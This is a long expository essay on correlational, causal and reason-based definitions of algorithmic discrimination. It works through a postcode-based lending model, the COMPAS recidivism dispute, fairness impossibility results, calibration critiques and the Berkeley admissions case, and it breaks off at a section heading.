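# Causal, Correlational and Reason-Based Definitions of Algorithmic Discrimination, and the Problem of Intent in Statistical Models

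## What discrimination means and three ways to define it

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when decisions that rely on a statistical model disadvantage people along lines of race, sex or a similar trait. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and some American courts use them in setting bail. Lawyers and computer scientists call these traits protected attributes because law or morality restricts decisions based on them. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, for instance, forbids creditors to discriminate on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age.

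It is hard to say what a ban on racial discrimination covers when nobody told the model to consider race and it never received race as an input. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) treat discrimination as wrongful consideration on the basis of group membership, and add that "on the basis of" is as much of a problem as "wrongful". Some writers define discrimination by a gap in outcomes between groups, others by whether race affected the decision, and others by the decisionmaker's reasons.

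### Fitting a statistical model

A statistical model of this kind is a rule that turns facts about a person into a prediction. A lender that wants one starts with records of past borrowers. Each record holds some features, written X, such as income, length of credit history and postcode. It also holds the outcome that the lender would like to know in advance, written Y and called the target: here, whether the borrower repaid. The lender's analysts choose a general form for the rule r(X), perhaps a weighted sum of the features, and a measure of error. A common measure is the sum of squared errors,

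Σ (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where i runs over the past borrowers and yᵢ is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who did not. Training is the search for the weights that make this sum as small as possible. With unlimited data and a flexible enough rule, the best score for any combination of features is simply the share of borrowers with those features who repaid.

A lender turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold. The *Classification* chapter of Fairness and Machine Learning describes a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. This lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is six in seven, or about 86 percent, so it should approve applicants who score above that and refuse the rest.

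People make several choices before this arithmetic starts, and the most important is the target. "Default", for example, has no single meaning. In data on credit scores from 2003, the US Federal Reserve counted people as delinquent if they had fallen 90 days behind on at least one account, or had acquired a public record item or a new collection account. Once analysts have chosen the target, training picks up whatever correlates with it, whether or not it is a cause. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with a track coach who picks runners by the color of their sneakers. If the only shop in the area sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet happen to be faster, the coach's rule works well even though blue sneakers don't make anyone faster.

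### Why leaving out race does not remove it

The obvious safeguard is to delete race and sex from the features before training. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, and Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, describes it as still the dominant paradigm. American law also requires it in credit scoring.

Removing a sensitive attribute from the data fails because other features carry the same information. When Barocas and colleagues wrote, visiting the website Pinterest was slightly correlated with being female, but not enough to reveal anyone's sex. A browsing history contains many such hints, which together allow a fairly accurate guess. If sex helps to predict the target and the remaining features jointly encode sex, training will produce much the same rule without it. They also imagine a start-up that predicts income from DNA. DNA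 does not record salaries, but it contains information about ancestry, which correlates with income in the United States. Deleting a few genetic markers would not remove that information.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter of Stanford's MSE 125 course notes, simulates 5,000 people in two groups of about equal size, with repayment rates of 49.9 and 60.4 percent. When a model uses group membership, repayment ability and a variable resembling postcode, its average predicted repayment rates for the two groups differ by 10.5 percentage points. The gap is 14.7 points for an "unaware" model that uses only the postcode variable. The persistence of the gap matters more than its growth, because the unaware model also lacks the measure of repayment ability, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing group membership.

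### Distinguishing, disadvantaging and wronging

To discriminate can simply mean to tell things apart. A state that lets only people who have passed the bar exam practice law discriminates in this sense, and the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this kind of discrimination ubiquitous. Prediction models are built to tell cases apart, and a credit score that was the same for everyone would be useless. In ordinary speech, though, people usually use the word to accuse someone of treating others wrongly.

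The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry gives a generic definition that falls between these uses: an act discriminates against someone if it disadvantages them because of a trait they have. An act can meet this definition without being wrong. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen prefers to add that the act must belong to a widespread pattern of such acts, and that the pattern must make it harmful or disrespectful, so that calling an act discrimination is a good but fallible sign that it is wrong. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson keeps moral conditions out of the definition because otherwise people tend to include them without examining them. His approach is better for comparing definitions because it lets a lender and its critics agree that a model discriminates while disagreeing about whether the discrimination is permissible.

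The law draws a further distinction. European law speaks of direct discrimination, and American law of disparate treatment, when someone treats a person worse because of a protected attribute: an employer fires a woman because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in the United States, is a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. An employer who fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches mentions nobody's sex but dismisses far more women than men. (A fire department might have a justification, if the work really demanded the height.)

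Whether discrimination is direct or indirect does not depend on whether it is deliberate, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry show. A manager with an unconscious bias can discriminate directly without meaning to, and a misogynist can discriminate indirectly on purpose by adopting the height rule to remove women.

### The three definitions

A correlational definition identifies discrimination with a specified statistical disparity between groups. The simplest version compares approval rates. If A is the protected attribute and Ŷ = 1 stands for an approval, a lender avoids discrimination when P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), meaning that it approves the same share of each group. Other versions compare error rates, or compare repayment rates among applicants with the same score. Anyone with a table of attributes, scores and outcomes can check these conditions, which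 is a large part of their appeal. But the table does not record how a gap arose, and a spiteful loan officer and an unequal society can produce the same difference in approval rates.

On a causal definition, discrimination is an effect of the protected attribute on the decision. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2017) gives a version of it: disadvantageous treatment "in some respect caused by the properties that distinguish the groups". Correlations do not establish what would happen if something changed. In an example from *Fairness and Machine Learning*, sixteen-year-old drivers may crash more often than eighteen-year-olds, but raising the driving age would achieve little if the cause is inexperience. To compute effects, researchers write down a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable arises from others and from chance. They then set one variable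 to a new value and calculate the result. Courts use a similar but less formal method, the but-for test, to decide whether the outcome would have been different had only the protected attribute been different. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) cites the American case *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the court asked whether a worker of another race, alike in all other respects, would have been treated the same way. The essay adds that this reading of the law is disputed. Some causal definitions count the total effect of race, while others count only its effect through certain pathways. In hiring, as Weinberger (2024) explains in *Discrimination Through the Lens of Philosophy of Science*, race may affect the decision both directly and indirectly, through qualifications.

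Under a reason-based definition, whether a decision is discriminatory depends on why the decisionmaker used a feature. In the usual version, a decisionmaker discriminates when one of their reasons for treating a person worse is the belief that the person has a certain trait. This belief need not be the main reason. An employer who fires a woman of a certain age to avoid absences after a pregnancy discriminates by sex, even if the employer cares only about keeping a full staff. The belief can be false, and the employer need not dislike women or think them inferior, but somebody must have the trait in mind.

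### A lender that never sees race

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry describes a lender whose model is trained on past loans without racial labels and learns that a borrower's postcode strongly predicts repayment. Postcode also correlates with race because of housing segregation. To simplify the case, suppose that postcode is the only feature, there are only two postcodes, and the lender uses the 86 percent threshold from above.

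| Postcode | White applicants | Black applicants | Share who repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 300 | 90% | approve |
| South | 200 | 700 | 80% | refuse |

Suppose too that, within each postcode, Black and white borrowers repay at the same rate.

The lender approves 80 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, so it discriminates heavily under the version of the correlational definition that compares approval rates. But in both groups, a score of 80 percent corresponds to an 80 percent repayment rate, and a score of 90 percent to a 90 percent rate. A critic who compared repayment rates at each score instead would find no disparity in the same table.

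Under a causal definition, whether the model discriminates depends on whether indirect effects of race count as discrimination. Race has no direct effect on the score because it is not among the model's inputs. An applicant in the South with a different race but the same postcode would get the same score. But suppose housing discrimination is part of the reason this applicant lives in the South. If the applicant had been white, they might have lived in the North, and the lender would have approved the loan. Race then affects the decision through the postcode.

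As for reasons, two lenders could run this identical model. One adopted postcode because it predicted repayment, and never thought about race. The other knew who lived where and adopted postcode to keep Black borrowers out. Their decisions would match down to the last applicant, and a reason-based definition would still condemn only the lender that set out to exclude. (Whether postcode is a proxy for race, a feature that stands in for it, is a separate dispute.)

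The choice of definition affects whether indirect discrimination counts as discrimination. If "because of" refers to a decisionmaker's reasons, a lender that never thought about race has not discriminated in the generic sense, even if the law says it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that if "because of" refers to causal explanation, the same formula can cover both direct and indirect discrimination.

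### Four questions about the same lender

People arguing over a case like this often fail to separate four questions: what discrimination is, what makes it wrong, how to prove it, and who is liable.

The three definitions cover only what discrimination is, and philosophers who agree on a definition still disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. Some say it is the harm, some the disrespect, and some the demeaning message that an act conveys. In one test case, a sexist employer fires a woman and convincingly conceals the motive, and she ends up in a better-paid job as a result. She is no worse off overall, but many people think the employer wronged her, which counts against a pure harm view. On another theory, the postcode lender's refusals are wrong because they compound an earlier injustice, carrying the effects of housing discrimination into credit. One could accept that objection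 without calling the refusals discriminatory.

Proving discrimination is a separate problem from defining it. The *Relative notions of fairness* chapter of Fairness and Machine Learning suggests checking outcomes for disparities as a way of "smoking out" deliberate discrimination by proxy. The gap between approval rates of 80 and 30 percent would then be evidence about the lender's reasons. Someone who holds a reason-based definition can use that evidence, and can withdraw the charge if an innocent explanation turns up. Someone who defines discrimination by approval rates would count the gap itself as discrimination, whatever the explanation.

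Liability concerns who must answer for the result, which may be the lender, the firm that sold it the model, or both. In *Indirect Discrimination*, the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau separates responsibility for cost from responsibility as culpability. This distinction lets us ask whether the lender should pay to put things right even if nobody there deserves blame.

### The puzzle about intent

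The phrase "because of" fits the employer who fires a woman for being a woman and the lender that chose postcodes to exclude Black borrowers. The lender had intent in the strict sense, since it acted to bring about a result rather than merely foreseeing it. A fitted model has no evident counterpart to this intent. Training gave postcode its weight because that value reduced the sum of squared errors. It moves the model toward refusing or approving applicants from the South, depending on which reduces the error.

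One response is to look for intent in the people around the model. *Discrimination & Equity*, an online text, points out that the designers may have no intent to discriminate, though it allows that animosity toward a group may partly explain the biases in the data. Managers who keep using the model after seeing the approval rates foresee the gap, but they may not want it. The people who once kept Black families out of the North wanted a racial result, but they made no decision about these loans.

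Unconscious bias raised a similar difficulty before algorithms did. When a manager's unconscious bias affects a decision, some philosophers, including Eidelson, reply that the trait can still be a tacit reason for it. Others set aside motivating reasons and ask only whether the trait causally explains the treatment. The first reply works only if there is a mind that represents the trait and responds to it. The postcode model contains two postcodes and a repayment rate for each, and it is not obvious what in it could count as a reason, even a tacit one.

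## The COMPAS risk score: discrimination defined by statistical disparities

A definition based on disparities avoids the puzzle about intent, because a gap between groups can exist whatever anyone's reasons were. The best-known dispute over such definitions concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Officials in many parts of the United States use it in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Its developer, Northpointe (now called Equivant), derives the scores from 137 questions about such things as prior arrests, crime among friends and family, employment and housing. None of the questions is about race. In 2016 the investigative news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was nonetheless biased against Black defendants.

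### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains where the figures came from. Reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as a recidivist if that person was arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some municipal ordinance violations. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

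| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had a low score. So COMPAS's mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favor of white ones.

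Northpointe replied that the right test is how often a prediction comes true. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again. The researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp similarly defended COMPAS because, at each score, about the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended. ProPublica had published the 63 and 59 percent figures itself, so the two sides disagreed less about the data than about which comparison to make.

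Some critics also thought that a score of 5 was too low to count as a prediction of reoffending, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that a large gap in error rates remains when the cutoff is raised to 8. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important processing error in the two-year datasets, which many later studies of fairness have reused.

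Both sides' percentages measure reoffending by new arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. A 2013 study of a rival risk score, quoted by ProPublica, suggested that "systematic bias within the justice system may distort the measurement of 'true' recidivism". If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, then some white defendants in the "no new arrest" rows did reoffend, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will not predict crimes equally well.

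### Five measures

Each side was relying on a general measure of fairness. In what follows, Y = 1 means that a person has a new arrest, S is the score, and Ŷ = 1 means that the tool flags the person as likely to reoffend. (For the lender, Ŷ = 1 was good news. Here it is bad news.)

| Measure | What must be the same for both groups | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all defendants flagged | 59% | 35% |
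| Predictive parity | Share of flagged defendants with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| Calibration | Share with a new arrest at each score | roughly equal | roughly equal |
| Equal false positive rates | Share flagged among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Equalized odds | False positive rate, and also the false negative rate (share not flagged among those with a new arrest) | 45% and 28% | 23% and 48% |

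Demographic parity is another name for the comparison of approval rates in the lending example. It has few defenders here. Chouldechova finds it hard to motivate for predictions of reoffending. The philosopher Brian Hedden points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that even an omniscient predictor would violate it whenever the groups' base rates differed.

Predictive parity, which is easy to confuse with calibration, compares P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1) across groups, taking everyone above the threshold together. Calibration compares P(Y = 1 | S = s) across groups at every score s. A calibrated tool can still fail predictive parity if the flagged members of one group cluster just above the threshold while those of the other have very high scores. Hedden's version of calibration also requires the share of people with each score who reoffend to equal that score, so that 70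 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend. This requirement makes sense only for probabilities, and COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, are not probabilities.

The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who are actually negative, as Lippert-Rasmussen explains in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*. Some summaries, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness, mistakenly divide by the number of people the tool predicted to be positive. On ProPublica's data, that calculation gives 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, which reverses the disparity.

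### Why no tool could pass every test

Chouldechova showed that a tool cannot satisfy both Northpointe's measure and ProPublica's when base rates differ between groups, unless it makes no mistakes. The proof is short. In a group of n people, let p be the base rate, the share who will be arrested again. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who will be arrested again, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates.

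The group contains np future recidivists, and the tool flags np(1 − FNR) of them. These are the true positives. Since they make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the n(1 − p) people who will have no new arrest gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

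If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 3,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 1,500 people will have a new arrest, and the tool flags 1,050 of them. Those 1,050 are 60 percent of the people it flags, so it also flags 700 of the 1,500 who will have no new arrest, a false positive rate of about 47 percent. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The tool flags 630 of the 900 people who will have a new arrest and 420 of the 2,100 who will not, a false positive rate of 20 percent.

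Better tuning cannot remove this conflict. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 20 percent while keeping PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 70 percent of that group's recidivists. The designers could instead give both groups a false positive rate of 20 percent and a false negative rate of 30 percent, but then 78 percent of flagged people in the first group would be arrested again, against 60 percent in the second, and the tool would treat the groups unequally by Northpointe's measure.

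In the Broward data the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable once a flag indicated about the same risk in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a parallel result for scores. If a tool is calibrated, the two groups cannot have equal average scores both among recidivists and among non-recidivists, again unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. These theorems, often called the impossibility of fairness, rule out satisfying a combination of statistical measures, so they are no obstacle for someone who thinks only one of the measures matters.

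### The case for error rates

ProPublica's measure matters most when a score leads directly to a penalty. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives every high-risk defendant a fixed maximum penalty and everyone else a fixed minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average penalty between the groups then equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum. With ProPublica's figures and a gap of ten months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two months longer on average than their white counterparts.

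Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the two camps measure different kinds of thing. Predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score. Fairness usually concerns how we act, and she argues that the balance between false positives and false negatives is more informative about that. COMPAS's false positive rate was 1.6 times its false negative rate for Black defendants but only about half its false negative rate for white defendants, so it erred more toward caution with Black defendants and more toward leniency with white defendants.

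Hellman treats the imbalance as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself. Babic and Johnson King, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also treat a difference in this ratio as prima facie evidence, but of a failure to care equally about the groups. Lazar and Stone instead call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without making predictions for others unreasonably worse. COMPAS does better on that test, since ProPublica found that it ranked a random pair of defendants correctly by risk about 62 percent of the time for both races.

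### Hedden's coins

Hedden tests eleven statistical criteria by looking for a plainly fair algorithm that violates them. In the example, each person is randomly given a coin and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

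Suppose room A has twelve people with coins labeled 0.75 and eight with coins labeled 0.125, while room B has ten with coins labeled 0.6 and ten with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the labeled rates, each room gets ten heads and ten tails, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, and the false negative rates are 10 percent and 40 percent, respectively. Predictive parity also fails, because 75 percent of the heads predictions are correct in room A and 60 percent in room B. Calibration is the only one of the eleven criteria that still holds.

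The gaps arise because many people in room B are near the threshold. Error rates depend on how close people are to it, even when the algorithm treats everyone with the same coin identically. Hedden concludes that a criterion is not necessary for fairness if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate it.

One objection is that nothing happens to anybody in this story, so there is nothing to be unfair about. Hedden answers that one could attach payoffs to the predictions and still find no unfairness toward people because of their room. A more serious objection is that rooms are nothing like races, since nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, and being there does not change anyone's coin. Hedden grants this, but says that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary. He is right about that, but his example doesn't rule out the narrower claim that unequal error rates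 are unfair when group membership has shaped the features the model relies on, as race has.

The example also relies on more than statistics. We judge the algorithm fair because we know how it produces its predictions and how people came to be in the rooms. Hedden doubts that algorithms have motivating reasons, and he suggests understanding unfairness "in virtue of" group membership in causal or explanatory terms. He is therefore judging statistical criteria by a non-statistical standard.

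He argues only briefly for calibration itself. If a score of 0.7 went with different chances of reoffending in different groups, it would be different evidence depending on the person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He leaves open whether calibration is necessary for fairness and thinks it is probably not sufficient. The postcode lender's scores, for example, were calibrated by race even when the owner had picked postcodes to keep Black borrowers out.

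### What does Emily's score mean?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues against the idea that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whoever receives them, which underlies Hedden's defense and which calibration's critics often share. Real people belong to many groups at once, and a score can be calibrated for some of these groups and not for others.

In Hu's example, Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8. The predicted outcome occurs for 80 percent of white people with that score, and for the same share of Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, so the tool is calibrated by race and by age. But the figure is 67.5 percent for women with a score of 8, 92.5 percent for men, and 70 percent for white women aged 20. Emily's estimated likelihood of the outcome therefore depends on which group we use to calculate it.

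Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the one that gives her own probability. Calibration by race would settle what Emily's score means only if race were the right class for her and for everyone else the tool scores. In that case, no further fact about her, such as her sex or a disability, should change the estimate of her probability. Calibrating for more groups helps with accuracy, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because one can always define a group as the people the predictor got wrong.

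A defender might make the weaker claim that calibration gives scores the same meaning across groups on average. Hu replies that the tool scores individuals and that there is no separate "woman score" for calibration to equalize. This weaker claim also lacks what made calibration attractive, the promise of helping a judge interpret the score of the person in court. If the defender had a method for choosing the right reference class, the judge could look up the correct probability directly and would not need calibration.

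Another response is to decide on moral grounds which groups matter. The philosopher Benjamin Eva does this for a different measure, which requires the gap between groups' average scores to track the gap between their base rates. In one of his examples, an imagined insurer's tool scores drivers by credit rating alone, so older drivers get the same scores as younger drivers with similar credit. But older drivers with good credit are safer than their younger counterparts, and older drivers with bad credit are more dangerous than theirs. The two errors cancel out, and Eva judges the tool fair to older drivers. Hu thinks this does little for careful older drivers, whose scores still overstate their risk.

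In discrimination law, though, choosing groups on moral grounds is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the law has already singled out race and sex. Hu accepts that a regulator can still check calibration by race as a diagnostic. But Hu's argument undermines the inference from a group statistic to a claim about how a tool treated Emily, and that inference is equally doubtful for error rates. Hu concludes that no purely statistical criterion can establish that an algorithm was unfair to someone because of their group.

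### Comparing people at equal risk

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) shifts attention from predictions to decisions. It proposes measuring disparities that a legitimate aim does not justify, "regardless of intent". Its example is the New York police practice of stopping pedestrians and sometimes frisking them for weapons.

Researchers usually test for discrimination by comparing decisions across races after adjusting for every recorded factor that could have influenced them, a method sometimes called a kitchen-sink regression. This method can miss discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion, a rule that excluded many Black workers and had little to do with doing the job well. Suppose the company had promoted everyone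 with a diploma and nobody without one. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would find no racial gap, because Black and white workers with the same schooling would have been treated the same. Adjusting for a requirement whose justification is in dispute produces what the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias.

Risk-adjusted regression adjusts only for what would justify the decision. Jung and colleagues first estimate each person's risk R = P(W = 1 | X), where W = 1 means that the person is carrying a weapon and X is everything the officer knew. They then fit a model in which the chance of a frisk depends on R and on race alone:

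P(frisk) = β(race) + β(risk) × R

The measure of disparate impact for Black pedestrians is β(Black) − β(white). It is positive if officers frisked Black pedestrians more often than white pedestrians who were equally likely to be armed. The comparison now adjusts for a feature such as "furtive movements" only to the extent that it predicts weapons.

The data cover 2.2 million stops between 2008 and 2011. Jung and colleagues trained the risk model on frisks from the first two years and applied it to stops from the last two. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 percent of the Black pedestrians and 58 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians, a raw gap of 13 to 14 percentage points. The kitchen-sink regression shrinks the gap to 3 or 4 points, while adjusting for risk alone widens it to about 15. It widens because the stopped white pedestrians were on average more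 likely to be armed, yet officers frisked them less often.

The risk estimates behind these numbers are uncertain. Police forms omit some of what officers saw, and nobody knows whether the people who were not frisked had weapons. To see how much this could matter, Jung and colleagues deleted the sections of the form that describe the circumstances of the stop and re-estimated everyone's risk. The estimates moved by 0.7 percentage points on average, which is large when only 1.7 percent of frisks turn up a weapon. Errors of that size in the original estimates would still leave a gap above 7.5 points for both groups, so the errors would have to be much larger to account for the whole disparity.

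The method avoids the problem shown by Hedden's coin example because it compares people at the same level of risk, so close calls no longer distort the result. It also tends to favor Northpointe's side of the COMPAS dispute. If the scores captured everything known about each defendant's risk, a judge who detained everyone above one threshold would treat equally risky people alike, and the gap in false positive rates would not count as disparate impact. But R still depends on which facts go into X, so the reference class problem remains.

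Averaging across risk levels is a problem here too. At low risk, officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians, and at high risk the order was reversed. Which group fared worse overall depends on how one weights the risk levels, and Jung and colleagues know of no legal rule for choosing the weights. The method also requires agreement on which outcome to predict. For a frisk, finding a weapon is a fairly clear choice, but college admissions officers pursue several aims that are hard to quantify.

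### A disparity without its history

ProPublica's reporters could test for a disparity without Northpointe's proprietary formula, and Northpointe could respond using the same table. Neither side needed a causal model of how race affects arrests, or evidence that the company or the software had a motive. Jung and colleagues can likewise apply one method to police officers and to hiring tools built on language models, without deciding whether either acted for racial reasons.

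As with the lender's approval rates, the table does not show how the gap arose. Police may patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, which would raise both the prior arrests that go into the score and the new arrests that seem to confirm it. Poverty and segregation may have produced a real difference in offending. Or a developer may have chosen questions to raise Black defendants' scores. Each could produce the same four counts for each race, but the remedies differ: changes to policing, social policy or the tool. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, which depends on the institutions that use them.

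## Berkeley graduate admissions: discrimination defined by causal pathways

On a causal definition, whether a gap between groups is discriminatory depends on how it arose. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for the fall of 1973. The university admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, but few departments favored men by more than chance would explain.

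### The missing 277 women

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications to 101 departments at Berkeley. All three worked at the university, and Hammel was an associate dean of the Graduate Division, whose admissions they were checking. Berkeley had admitted about 44 percent of the 8,442 men and 35 percent of the 4,321 women. If it had admitted both sexes at the same rate, 277 more women would have got in, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

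Faculty in each department made most of the admissions decisions, so the next step was to find the departments responsible. Sixteen had no female applicants or had rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26, and six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64. Bickel and colleagues remark that a deficit of 277 women should not simply disappear when admissions are examined by department.

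The gap arose because men and women had applied to different departments. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2 percent of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted women tended to be harder to get into. Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected number of women admitted to each department and added up the results, which came to 1,433. Berkeley had admitted 1,493 women, or 60 more than expected. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

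Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) give figures for the six largest departments in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a textbook excerpt with the same title as the earlier paper.

| Department | Women who applied | Men who applied | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 825 | 82% | 62% |
| B | 25 | 560 | 68% | 63% |
| C | 593 | 325 | 34% | 37% |
| D | 375 | 417 | 35% | 33% |
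| E | 393 | 191 | 24% | 28% |
| F | 341 | 373 | 7% | 6% |

Together these six departments admitted 45 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women who applied, although women had the higher admission rate in four of them. Freedman and colleagues remove the effect of department choice by applying each sex's admission rates to the same mix of departments. The adjusted admission rates are 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women.

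Bickel and colleagues use "bias" for a statistical association between sex and admission, and "discrimination" for decisions influenced by sex when sex is immaterial to the applicant's qualifications. They concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women, and traced the gap in admission rates to earlier education. Girls got less preparation in mathematics, and departments that required little mathematics were generally harder to enter, partly because their students took longer to finish and so freed fewer places. Upbringing and schooling had "shunted" women toward fields that were crowded and less well funded.

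### A university with two departments

In a simplified example, Engineering admits 60 percent of its applicants and English admits 20 percent, regardless of sex.

| Department | Men who apply | Men admitted | Women who apply | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| English | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

A structural causal model turns this story into equations. Let A be the applicant's sex, D the department and Ŷ = 1 an offer of admission. Each applicant also has two background numbers, U_D and U_Y, drawn at random between 0 and 1. U_D stands for everything else that affects the choice of department, and U_Y for everything else that affects the admission decision.

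D = Engineering if U_D < 0.8 (for a man) or U_D < 0.2 (for a woman); otherwise English

Ŷ = 1 if U_Y < 0.6 (in Engineering) or U_Y < 0.2 (in English); otherwise 0

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. Here the graph is A → D → Ŷ. If the committees also considered sex, the graph would also have an arrow directly from A to Ŷ.

An intervention, written do(), replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. P(Ŷ = 1 | D = Engineering) is the probability among people who chose Engineering, while P(Ŷ = 1 | do(D = Engineering)) is the probability if everyone were sent there. Both are 60 percent in this model, but they would differ if something unrecorded affected both the choice of department and the decision.

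The total effect of sex is the change in the chance of admission when one sets A to "man" rather than "woman" and lets everything downstream adjust:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = man)) − P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = woman)) = 0.52 − 0.28 = 0.24

To isolate the direct effect, the computer scientist Judea Pearl imagined an experiment in which all the women keep their department preferences but change the sex on their application forms to male. Write Ŷ(a, D(a′)) for the decision about a person whom the committee sees as having sex a, but who applies where they would have applied with sex a′. Following the formulas in Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, the natural direct and indirect effects are

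direct: P(Ŷ(man, D(woman)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(woman, D(woman)) = 1) = 0.28 − 0.28 = 0

indirect: P(Ŷ(woman, D(man)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(woman, D(woman)) = 1) = 0.52 − 0.28 = 0.24

So the whole gap runs through the choice of department.

In larger graphs with several indirect routes, a path-specific effect measures the influence along only some of them. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) imagine a college where race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their admission test scores both by improving their real preparation and by giving them access to test coaching. The college might accept the influence through preparation but not through coaching. To measure the coaching route alone, one computes an applicant's test score using their actual preparation but the opportunities they would have had if they were of a different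 race.

The natural direct effect is an average, so it can be zero even when individual departments discriminate, if their biases cancel out. Bickel and colleagues noted the same problem with their own summary figure. They invented two departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare", one of which admits 50 too few women and the other 50 too many. The campus total shows no bias, although both departments discriminate. A stricter test fixes the department as well as the sex, and requires P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a), do(D = d)) to be the same for both sexes in every department d.

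### Resolving variables and proxies

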